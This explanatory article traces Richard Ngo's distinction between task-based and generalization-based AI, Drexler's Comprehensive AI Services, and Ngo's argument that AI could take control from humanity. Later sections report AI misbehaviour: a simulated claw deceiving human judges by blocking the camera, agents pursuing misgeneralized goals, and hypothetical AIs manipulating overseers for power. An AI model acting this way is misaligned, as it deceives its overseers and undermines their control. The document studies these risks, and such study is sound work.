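# Richard Ngo's distinction between task-based and generalization-based AI

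## Drexler's AI services and Ngo's reply, 2019

In his September 2020 report "AGI safety from first principles", the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways of building AI that does well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system specifically for each task. In the generalization-based approach, they build a system that can do new tasks with little or no task-specific training, by generalizing from earlier experience. Ngo had discussed many of these ideas in January 2019 in an exchange with Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected general capability to come from a growing collection of AI services, with no need for a single general system.

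Most of the systems in that exchange are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training a network means running it on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as an English sentence with its French translation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, perhaps in a game or a simulated world, and receives a score called a reward instead of the right answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to score higher. Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples or tasks.

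Generalization is success on cases that were absent from training. Every useful system generalizes to some extent. For example, a network that labels photographs of cats has to label cats that were not in its training data. Ngo's distinction concerns a broader kind of generalization, from tasks a system has practiced to tasks it has not. Task-specific training is the experience a system needs on a particular task before it does that task well, whether humans or other AIs run the training.

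Ngo starts from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as the ability to do well on a broad range of tasks. Both approaches could satisfy it. A collection of a thousand separately trained skills would qualify, and so would one system that learned those skills as needed. Ngo and Drexler use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, differently. In Ngo's 2020 report, it means AI that generalizes well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract ones with little data. Drexler mostly used it more narrowly, for a single self-improving agent that pursues goals in the world.

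### A service for every task

Drexler (2019) criticized the focus on that kind of agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report assembled from documents that had circulated among AI safety researchers since late 2016. Earlier writing, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had tended to model advanced AI as a rational agent with a goal. Drexler proposed starting from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for, and called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services.

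Drexler starts from the idea that AI systems perform tasks for a client, who may be a person or another program. These tasks are bounded, meaning they call for a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. His usual example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation, and is done. Extra resources or protection against being switched off would not help it translate the sentence at hand, however capable it becomes.

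Drexler next turns to research and development. If advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, they will also make it possible to automate the parts of AI development that people still do by hand. Drexler could point to early cases in which reinforcement learning had found new network architectures and better training algorithms, though people still had to define what the search ranged over and would have to "for some time to come". The conclusion follows, but it depends entirely on the initial assumption, which doesn't specify what sort of AI would do the hardest of those tasks.

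Once AI does most of the development work, people can get a new capability by requesting a new service. Some systems interpret the request, others propose designs, and others train, test and monitor the service. Drexler equated general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop capabilities. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, that "comprehensive" has the same role in the framework's name as "general" has in AGI. No system in this process has to modify itself, because each one builds a separate system that can stay fixed until the next release.

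Drexler also pictured services as tiles covering a space of tasks, in which each task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Broader services are larger tiles, and uncovered areas represent services that nobody has built yet.

The picture could also serve as a design for assigning tasks to services. Neural networks already represent sentences, images and products as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the inner product *q · k* of two vectors *q* and *k* after each is scaled to length one. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0, so a value well above 0 marks a neighbor. If each task has a vector *q* and each service has a vector *k*, a dispatcher can send the task to the service that matches best. A 2017 algorithm that Drexler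 cited could already find 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor.

When no existing service covers a task, a second layer of systems uses metalearning (learning how to learn new tasks) to produce one. Drexler compared services to tiles covering a floor, and described these systems as broad tiles with a delay, because the first use requires data and computing time. A third layer of AI research systems, which is broader still and needs more resources, searches for suitable architectures, training methods and data. In this model, new tasks therefore still get task-specific training, but automated developers run it.

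Drexler considered two common arguments for why general agents would be needed. The first was that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably turn into such an agent. Drexler replied that improvement can happen across many loosely connected tools, as it does in today's research community. The second was that agents would be too valuable to forgo. He replied that a service for building services already supplies whatever people wanted the agent for. Although he argued that general agents are unnecessary, Drexler thought people would likely build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, and he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

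### How much a service may know

Drexler argued that an AI service could have a bounded task and still need broad knowledge. Translating everything well would take an understanding of human motives, sports, chemistry, history and much else, and developers would have strong incentives to supply it. Google's translation network had by then learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. A multilingual version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), no more than the single-pair model used, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models in quality. Inside the network, sentences that meant the same thing in different languages clustered together. Drexler took this as a sign that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of language. This single system generalized across tasks, though only closely related ones.

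The report places almost as few limits on how systems learn. Drexler found it plausible that general learning ability requires human-like learning from open-ended experience, and he expected researchers to keep training curious, exploring agents in simulated worlds. Developers could then apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks, and extracting a skill from a trained system might be easier than learning it from experience alone. If no existing service quite fitted a new task, developers could fine-tune the network from a similar one.

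Drexler did doubt that one undifferentiated system, trained as a whole, would be the best way to do everything. For example, reinforcement learning on a single system seemed to him an implausible way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving, since researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He found "single-system generalization" across the full diversity of human knowledge "difficult to imagine".

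Drexler also argued that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because off-task abilities use resources and optimization removes them. This argument works only if those abilities don't help with the task. If the most efficient way to get very good at one task is to build a system that is good at many, optimization will favor the broader system. The multilingual translator already gave some reason to take that possibility seriously.

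In the report, Drexler firmly rejected the ideas that general capability needs a single agent and that capable systems need far-reaching goals of their own. He allowed for many possibilities in how a system acquires its skills.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo (2019) responded on 12 January in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, after several months of conversations with Drexler. The first version of the post opened by conceding that limited AI services would become superhuman in many ways significantly before any single, strongly superhuman AGI existed. A reader asked whether this was already true, since computers have long beaten people at arithmetic. Ngo admitted that the claim was mealy-mouthed and sharpened it to say that services able to replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs will come significantly before a single superhuman AGI.

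Ngo's proposed mechanism was that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, but still not understand law as people do.

Drexler and Ngo disagreed about what would come after AI services. Ngo argued that more powerful services are individually harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

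On goals, Ngo argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, possibly with an instruction like "maximise shareholder value". By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. A service that coordinates all the others would pose a similar problem. To carry out complex plans, it would need superhuman planning, wide knowledge and very long training episodes, and Ngo saw no clear reason why such training would leave it with bounded aims.

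One commenter replied that people would keep making strategic decisions for a good while. The commenter suggested that an executive might use an AI adviser the way a driver uses a map application, nearly always following it but checking for closed roads. Ngo answered that this makes the AI the chief executive and the human the board of directors. The commenter agreed that such an adviser would be risky, but did not accept that it would behave like a literal maximizer of some long-term goal. They did not resolve the disagreement, and neither had a working system to cite as evidence.

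Ngo also argued from precedent. The only general intelligence we know of is a species of agentlike individuals with open-ended goals, and if AI progress resembles evolution, which was a semi-random search with a lot of computing power, its products may resemble evolution's. This is the weaker part of the post because, as one reader pointed out, the outcome of a search depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, whereas AI researchers select for programs that make money or impress other researchers, and those might well be services. Another reader preferred the history of technology as a guide. Ngo made the fair but limited reply that no past technology has looked like a unified agent, but none has looked like a distributed system able to do every human task either.

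Some of the assumptions in this exchange are now dated. Ngo reported that many researchers expected AGI to come from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. The post's only example of learning from text, the imitation lawyer, illustrates a narrow service. In the comments, Ngo described the field as biased toward agents, but offered to withdraw the claim if most researchers took AGI from supervised learning as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that researchers had good reason not to, because supervised learning limits a system to human performance.

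Ngo thought Drexler's model might be a good account of the early steps toward AGI but was a worse one of "the period I'm most worried about". He expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and a stronger drive to improve themselves, and he thought global coordination was unlikely to stop people from building them. In the comments, he sketched an alternative in which services spread through every industry but never become truly comprehensive, while research on agents continues in parallel and eventually overtakes them. The main respondent thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's, and suggested that with enough delay, services could help contain any new agents. When pressed for odds, the respondent offered "maybe something like 5%" and called the number completely made up.

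Another commenter doubted that services were the safer option, arguing that services that reduce risk seem to need general reasoning, while many that increase it can be narrow technical problem-solvers, so the dangerous ones would probably arrive first. Ngo called this a good point and replaced the post's closing sentences with a more measured conclusion, in which he valued Comprehensive AI Services more as a research agenda than as a forecast.

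Ngo's most important objection concerned whether tasks can be divided among separate services. Ngo used writing the post itself as an example. It drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed over months of talking and reading and constantly revised during the writing, and it is hard to see how separate services would divide up that understanding. Ngo accepted modules but objected to requiring that humans specify, or at least understand, what each one does, since networks trained end to end were already beating hand-designed arrangements. Without that requirement, however, the word "service" loses its meaning, because each lobe of the brain would count as one. Ngo's main respondent in the comments agreed that decomposability was the crux.

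Ngo added that even if tasks can be separated, people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system. A system that could also learn new tasks as fast as humans do would be even more efficient, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

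Ngo added that metalearning does not fit naturally into Drexler's model. This is too strong, since Drexler relies on metalearning to cover tasks that existing services do not. But in Drexler's model metalearning produces a trained service for someone else to use, while Ngo was describing a system that does the new task itself. Ngo also moves too quickly in the last step of his argument. Fast learning and shared faculties are reasons to expect one system in place of many, but they do not show that the system will have open-ended goals, and Drexler had argued at length that human-like skills can exist without human-like goals. In his 2020 report, Ngo made the point about retraining central and argued about goals separately.

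## The distinction Ngo drew in 2020

Ngo introduces the two approaches in his report's section on superintelligence, just after adjusting Legg's definition of intelligence. Doing well on a broad range of tasks requires both understanding how to do them and the motivation to apply that understanding. Ngo uses "intelligence" to mean only the understanding and leaves motivation for later in the report. The distinction is therefore about whether an AI comes to understand its tasks by being optimized for each one or by generalizing from earlier experience.

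Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to design ways to apply to each task. Computers can likewise process almost any input, but someone has to write detailed instructions for every piece of software. Ngo also classed the reinforcement learning agents of the time as task-based, because they played StarCraft, Dota 2 or Go very well only after a great deal of experience at that particular game.

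AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how specific that experience could be. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz five games to none. StarCraft players choose one of three races, and AlphaStar had learned to play only one of them, against opponents using the same race, on a single map. DeepMind could have used the same training process for another race, but would have had to run it again.

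### The evidence from GPT-2

Ngo's main examples of the generalization-based approach are OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text and then achieved state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks, without fine-tuning for any of them. Earlier language systems had scored well only after training on specific tasks and datasets. He added that GPT-3 had shown "even more impressive behaviour".

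Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained why predicting text might teach a model other tasks. A language model breaks the probability of a text *x* into a series of predictions, one for each symbol *s*, given the symbols before it:

*p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)*

A system built for a single task only has to learn *p(output | input)*, such as the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A system that does many tasks has to learn *p(output | input, task)*, because the right output also depends on the task. But the task can be part of the text. An instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation, is a string of symbols, and a model that predicts such strings well enough can translate. Radford and colleagues suspected that ordinary web pages contain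 many such demonstrations. They trained GPT-2 on about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested it on other datasets without further training, a setting researchers call zero-shot.

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets. These datasets mostly test text prediction, which the model was trained to do, but on unfamiliar kinds of text. GPT-2 also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of resolving ambiguous sentences. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

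The results on other tasks were much weaker. GPT-2 scored 55 in reading comprehension, where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems without the 127,000 training examples they used, but the best specially trained system was close to the human score. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three random sentences from the article. In translating French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had also learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look up documents. Radford and colleagues judged its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practical applications. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also listed the records first and then acknowledged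 that GPT-2 fell short of specialized systems on these other tasks.

Ngo's summary is therefore too generous. GPT-2 set most of its records on tests that closely resembled its training, and it generally did worse the farther a task was from predicting text. The low scores are still better evidence for Ngo's idea than the records. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, yet GPT-2 still learned to translate a little. Adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for a short summary) after an article also raised its summary score by 6.4 points, which suggests that a few words could bring out a skill nobody had trained separately. GPT-2 showed that skills could carry over, though usually well below the level that direct training achieved.

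Ngo's other example is the human species. Evolution gave people the ability to learn quickly, process what they sense, and deal with one another. Childhood adds language and knowledge of modern society. Almost none of this learning happens on the economically useful tasks that adults perform. Ngo particularly credits abstraction, which lets people find the common structure in different situations without learning each one from scratch. Communication then lets them share what they find.

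Perhaps something peculiar to human evolution was essential, such as a social arms race that made our ancestors clever enough to pass on culture. Ngo replied that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. He also thought the brain was too messy for intelligence to depend on precise quantum effects in neurons. This is a reasonable case that the generalization-based approach can work eventually, but it doesn't settle which approach will succeed at a given task first.

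### A spectrum of tasks

Ngo treats the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, because the way people divide up tasks can be quite arbitrary. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. According to Ngo, its developers then tested it against humans, who have different strategies and playing styles. Playing itself and playing humans are very similar, and one could call them the same task or say that AlphaZero generalized from one task to the other.

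Ngo seems to have misremembered the tests. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported matches against other programs: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and the earlier AlphaGo Zero in Go. The program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was AlphaGo, an older DeepMind program. But Ngo's example works just as well with a program as the opponent. Stockfish relied on rules that strong human players had helped to write, and it searched about 60 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 60 thousand. AlphaZero had never trained against anything like it, but in 1,000 games it won 155 and lost six.

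AlphaStar is closer to what Ngo described, since it learned mostly by playing against other versions of itself. A later version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players in online games against people, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. However, AlphaStar's training began with imitating human games, so human styles of play were not entirely new to it.

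A system's place on the spectrum also depends on what counts as the system. AlphaZero's learning algorithm was fairly general, and it mastered chess, shogi and Go with almost no adjustment. But in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, starting from random settings, so nothing learned from chess helped with Go. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Ngo's definitions concern the trained system, and each of these three is firmly task-based.

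GPT-2's translation ability belongs farther along the spectrum, but exactly where is debatable. Some of the web pages in its training data quoted a French phrase and gave its meaning in English, so the model had some training in translation, though nobody had set out to teach it. Ngo was mainly interested in the far end of the spectrum, where AIs do economically important tasks by generalizing from very different ones. He thought this would require far better generalization than reinforcement learning agents were capable of in 2020.

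### The chief executive argument

Ngo expected direct training to get a long way wherever developers can gather a lot of data. To show where it would run into trouble, he used the job of a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire, and writes speeches. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Each of these tasks depends on very broad context, including the company's industry, size, location and culture, its competitors, the governments it deals with, and how all of this will change over decades.
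2. Training an AI directly for the job would take a great deal of experience of the job. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.
3. Developers can't generate that experience by simulation, as they do for games, because the simulation would have to cover too much of the world.
4. They can't collect it from real executives either, because there are too few of them.
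5. AIs can learn skills such as planning and fast learning on other tasks where data is plentiful, and then adapt to the job with little further training, as people do.
6. So AIs that generalize will perform well as chief executives before AIs trained directly for the job do.

AlphaZero gives a sense of the scale in the second step. It trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 board positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions for each game it learned. If the chief executives of 500 large companies each made ten important decisions every working day, and someone recorded them all, they would need about 2,300 years to produce as many examples. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because learning from good human examples can take far less data than learning by trial and error. But executives also wait years to learn whether a decision was right, whereas AlphaZero got a result at the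 end of every game.

In the first step, Ngo argues that building separate systems for tasks such as speeches and hiring would not be an easy solution, because a good speech or a good hire depends on the whole company's situation. Each system would therefore need much the same broad understanding, even though developers could find plenty of speeches, and perhaps plenty of hiring decisions, to train on. He had made a similar point in 2019 about dividing the work of writing a blog post among services.

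The fifth step has the least support. The first four show that direct training would be hard, but they do not show that generalization will be good enough any sooner. Ngo supports that claim with the human precedent and a hypothetical agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world and picks up planning and learning abilities it can use in the real one. GPT-2 had shown similar generalization in language at a low level, but nobody had shown it for anything like running a company.

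Ngo conceded that direct training might eventually produce AIs that exceed human performance even on these tasks, through "a herculean research and engineering effort", perhaps with help from other task-based AIs. He expected AIs that generalize to arrive well before such an effort became possible. His argument is therefore about which approach will succeed first, and someone who believes that both will eventually succeed could accept it.

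The report's forecasts differ in how confident they are:

- On driving, Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalization-based approach did.
- On medicine, law and mathematics, he thought the task-based approach might automate most of the tasks involved, provided that developers could gather the right training data.
- For chief executives, he expected the generalization-based approach to succeed first. He thought roughly the same argument applied to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists whose work changes how their field thinks.
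- He thought it very likely that people would eventually build AGI, but he gave no date and did not rest the argument on one.

The second forecast covers most of the tasks in a profession and leaves open who or what would do the rest. Ngo's distinction could separate a mathematician who proves theorems in an established field from one who founds a new field.

### What counts as training

Ngo's phrase "little or no task-specific training" leaves some doubt about whether an AI's solo practice at a task counts as training. If it does, almost nothing qualifies as generalization, since people also practice. If it doesn't, AlphaZero could qualify, because it practiced entirely by itself.

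Ngo put game-playing agents in the task-based approach because they did well only at games they had a lot of experience with, though much of that experience came from playing against themselves. He expected AIs that generalize to adapt to new tasks quickly. This suggests that the two approaches differ in how much experience of a task a system needs, so an AI could practice a task briefly and still belong to the generalization-based approach.

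AlphaStar shows how much experience direct training can take. DeepMind reported that each agent trained on up to 200 years of play, in addition to the human games that AlphaStar imitated at the start. That is about 1,200 times as much experience as an AI would get if it learned a new task in two months, a gap so large that the exact line between the two approaches hardly matters. A person who spends 30 years working up to the top job in a company also gets far less than 200 years of experience, though Ngo's phrase "little further training" understates such a career.

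AlphaStar's agents got their 200 years of experience in 14 days by playing many thousands of games in parallel. At that speed, two months of experience would take about 17 minutes. A company that wanted a StarCraft player might not care whether its supplier needed 17 minutes or two weeks, so Drexler's automated developers could serve it well. These developers would still be using the task-based approach as Ngo defines it, because they would optimize each new system specifically for its task.

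The difference matters much more for a chief executive. Developers can run thousands of StarCraft games at once, but they can't do the same with real companies, where a quarter's results take three months to arrive. An AI that needs 200 years of experience of the actual job can't get it faster by using more computers, while one that needs two months can start work. Counting experience is therefore the right choice for Ngo's argument, although computing time may be a better guide to cost where simulation is easy.

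### How skills are acquired and how they are sold

In the 2020 report, Ngo cites Drexler for the view that the task-based approach will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks, and says he is skeptical of it. His summary fairly describes how Drexler expected many new services to be developed. But it omits the services with broad knowledge that Drexler also allowed for, and it can give the impression that Ngo and Drexler were answering the same question.

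Ngo's question is how a system acquires its skills, which is separate from Drexler's main question of whether general capability takes one agent or many services. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it suggested that people could use such systems to build writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation tools and better speech recognition. A company could sell each of these as a separate service with a bounded task, even if the same model was behind all of them. Drexler's description would then fit the products, and Ngo's would fit how the model got its skills.

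Ngo thought superintelligence would most likely be a large group of AGIs rather than a single AGI working alone, because copying a trained AI takes few resources and the copies could divide a difficult task among themselves. Each AGI in the group could still learn new tasks quickly, which Drexler's services would not need to do. The table gives an example of each combination. The household robot and the chief executive are hypothetical.

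| How the skills are acquired | One agent | Many bounded services |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based approach | A household robot that developers train separately for each chore | AlphaZero's separate players for chess, shogi and Go |
| Generalization-based approach | An AI chief executive that learned to plan on other tasks | One language model sold as a writing assistant, a translator and a dialogue agent |

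## What the distinction does in Ngo's argument about risk

Ngo wrote his 2020 report to make the most compelling case he could that AGI might pose an existential threat. He calls the central worry the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because they are more intelligent than other animals, so AIs that surpass humans and don't want to obey them could take that control away. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

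1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would not want and compete with our own goals.
4. Such AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo first uses the distinction in his case for the premise about intelligence. He counts an AI as superintelligent only if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. An AI that generalizes as well as a person could plausibly become superintelligent because it has fewer physical limits. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and a neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. While copies of a task-based system only do more of the tasks it can already do, copies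 of an AGI could solve harder problems together by learning from one another's discoveries, and they could improve the training of their successors.

The distinction also affects Ngo's premises about goals. If an AI does much of its work in situations it never trained on, its behavior there depends on how both its skills and its motives generalize.

### Rewards that never arrive

Developers often treat a reward function, the rule that assigns scores in reinforcement learning, as a statement of what they want. This is reasonable for AlphaZero, which received its reward for winning the same games it went on to play, but less so for an AI chief executive that learned its skills on other tasks. The executive's reward function might be able to score a decision to close a factory, but if the AI never faced such a decision in training, that score never changed the network.

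A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let *π(s)* be the action a system takes in situation *s*, and let *R(s, π(s))* be the reward for it. Training adjusts the system to raise

*the average of R(s, π(s)) over the situations s that come up in training.*

Suppose two reward functions agree in every situation that arises in training and disagree everywhere else. Training with either one, from the same starting point, produces the same system. The developers may have intended only one of them, but nothing in the training favors it. The system's behavior in other situations depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others.

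Ngo concludes that people who train AIs to do well on novel tasks should treat objective functions as tools for shaping an AI's motivations and thinking, rather than as specifications of the goals they want. This applies to task-based systems to a lesser degree, since AlphaZero also met board positions it had never seen.

Ngo discussed the distinction with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a system based on people's judgments of its output. Ngo argued that the more an AI's behavior depends on generalization, the smaller the share of its training that supervision covers. Christiano answered that developers should also fine-tune models on real situations.

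For most jobs, this is a good answer. An AI that already has the skills may need only a few corrections to use them as people want, so there may be enough data to teach it good conduct even when there is too little to teach it to run a company. The answer is weaker for decisions that are rare, slow to play out or hard to judge, which are common in the jobs that concerned Ngo most. Supervisors can't wait ten years to see whether a ten-year strategy works before rewarding it. If they reward strategies that look convincing instead, they train the AI to produce convincing strategies, whether or not those strategies would work.

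### Goals learned in small settings

Ngo separates an AI's own goals from its design objective, which is what its developers trained it to do well. Insects build complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, without any insect having that goal. Ngo thought AlphaStar was probably competent in the same way. He was worried about AIs whose own goals are large enough in scale that resources, influence and survival would help achieve them.

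Training tasks will be smaller and shorter than many real ones, so training won't directly select for large-scale goals. Ngo expected goals to grow anyway, as human goals have. Evolution never significantly favored people who cared about events several centuries away, but some people now care about them. He suggested that an agent's goals are made up of its concepts, so if a concept carries over to new circumstances, a goal that refers to it will too. An AI might transfer its attitudes toward things in a simulation to their counterparts in the much larger real world. If training always rewarded it for accumulating resources, it might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible. Developers would also encourage some of this growth, because an AI serving as a chief executive would have to care about consequences years or decades ahead.

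Ngo was less sure in discussion, when a reader brought up Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo replied that the example doesn't explain what it means to give an AI a goal. An AI that was rewarded for solving math problems, and could only think about them, might have learned the goal of solving them by thinking. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives, but most people just order one, because their goal applies only within a normal context. Ngo was "pretty uncertain" whether AIs would limit their goals in this way by default.

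This concession is significant because an AI's skills could carry over to a much larger world while its goals remained modest. The premise about large-scale goals would then fail, even if Ngo was right about everything else.

### Ability without agency

Ngo also thought an AI could generalize well without being an agent. He describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits that a system can have to different degrees: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers around traffic.

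Ngo used language models as an example of how AI could become more capable without becoming more agentic. In 2020, they already generalized well enough to answer a wide range of questions. Ngo could imagine more training enabling them to answer questions that no human can, without giving them any of the six traits. The human visual system similarly does very useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

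Ngo's argument rests on the claim that agency won't arise unless training selects for it. He supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. AIs that do scientific research might therefore be easier to build than AIs with goals and desires, which are more deeply ingrained in people.

But some kinds of training do select for agency. In an open-ended simulated world, AIs that plan far ahead will generally do better, especially if they have competitors. Companies may also prefer agents because an AI that can work out how to reach a goal on its own is more useful. The premise about goals therefore depends heavily on how an AI learned to generalize. An AI trained on text and one trained by competing in a simulated world could both be generalization-based, but Ngo gives much more reason to worry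 about the second. Even then, a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power.

### The argument after 2020

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) rebuilt the argument around pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. An early version of the paper describes a phase in which AIs invent new sciences and do other work that people can't follow. Their behavior on novel tasks then depends mainly on how they generalize the goals they learned earlier, and much less on supervision. Little remains of Ngo's earlier uncertainty about the coffee example. The paper finds "little reason to expect generalization to stay within small-scale bounds" as AIs become more intelligent.

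Ngo and colleagues doubted that good goals would extend to new situations as readily as bad ones. An AI that learned to obey people might later manipulate them into giving instructions that bring it more power, much as an adult can persuade a child to eat something poisonous. The AI could extend what it learned into obeying people without manipulating them, but almost all the other possible extensions allow some kind of manipulation. Positive goals, such as human wellbeing, would have to extend correctly to very unfamiliar circumstances without people being able to fix mistakes.

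This reasoning is incomplete because networks don't learn generalizations at random, so the number of bad ones doesn't determine how likely they are. A simple idea of obedience that excludes manipulation may or may not be easier to learn than one with many loopholes, and experiments are a better way to find out than counting the possibilities.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) kept the core of the argument but stated it more mildly in the version they presented at a machine learning conference. They expected that as AIs learn from less data, their behavior on complex tasks will depend increasingly on how they generalize to unfamiliar situations. In those situations, an AI can fail through incompetence, which they call capability misgeneralization, or competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. Their example is a simple game that rewarded agents for opening boxes,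 each of which needed a key. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so every key was worth collecting. When researchers tested the agents with more keys than boxes, the agents skillfully went on collecting keys they couldn't use.

The paper also explains why better generalization of skills may not help. Consider a planner with two learned parts. One part, *p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)*, predicts the state of the world *s* at time *t* from the previous state and the action *a* taken there. The other, *p(rₜ | sₜ)*, predicts the reward *r* in that state. The planner compares courses of action by predicting where each one leads and how much reward it would bring. If its state predictions improve but its reward predictions remain biased, it becomes better at reaching the wrong outcome. This adds an important point to the 2020 distinction, that progress toward the generalization-based approach could make bad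 goals more dangerous without making them more likely.

Ngo and colleagues assume that training eventually stops, but in an endnote relevant to Christiano's proposal, they argue that continuing it would not remove the problem, because the world keeps changing. They cite an agent that learned to chop down trees and cut down all of them before it learned to leave some to regrow. So continued training may correct an AI, but it has to do so before the AI causes serious harm.

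The conference paper is less reassuring about agency than the 2020 report. It leaves open the possibility that language models acquire goals from learning to predict text, since they partly learn to imitate people who have goals.

### Danger without broad generalization

Task-based systems can be dangerous. As Ngo and colleagues note, people repurposed a drug-development AI to design chemical weapons. But people supplied the goal in that case, whereas the second species argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals. Ngo's example of an AI that plays the stock market very well without understanding how that affects society is closer to the argument. Such an AI could accumulate power without having power as a goal. The 2020 report mostly leaves this possibility aside.

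A task-based system can also behave badly on the task it was trained for. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. This failure came from a faulty reward and didn't involve generalizing to a new task.

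Large-scale goals don't strictly require broad generalization either. The 2024 paper acknowledges that they could appear if developers fine-tune AIs directly on ambitious, long-term tasks such as running organizations or outcompeting rivals. Rapid progress may also be possible without broad generalization. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that automated research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, and that this path does not rely on AGI agents.

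The four premises could therefore all be true in a world of task-based AI. The distinction changes where the danger is likely to come from and what would help. If developers train an AI on the same task it will do, they can watch it work and correct faults in its reward function. If the AI works mostly in unfamiliar situations, even a perfect reward function doesn't determine how it will behave there. If Ngo is right that relevant data is scarce, direct training is unlikely to produce an AI that can run a large organization, and generalization is the more pressing problem.

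### How conduct generalizes in experiments

One encouraging early result came from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which Ngo and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages. But InstructGPT also gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Other researchers conjectured that this was goal misgeneralization, which would mean that its obedience had also generalized to requests OpenAI didn't want it to follow.

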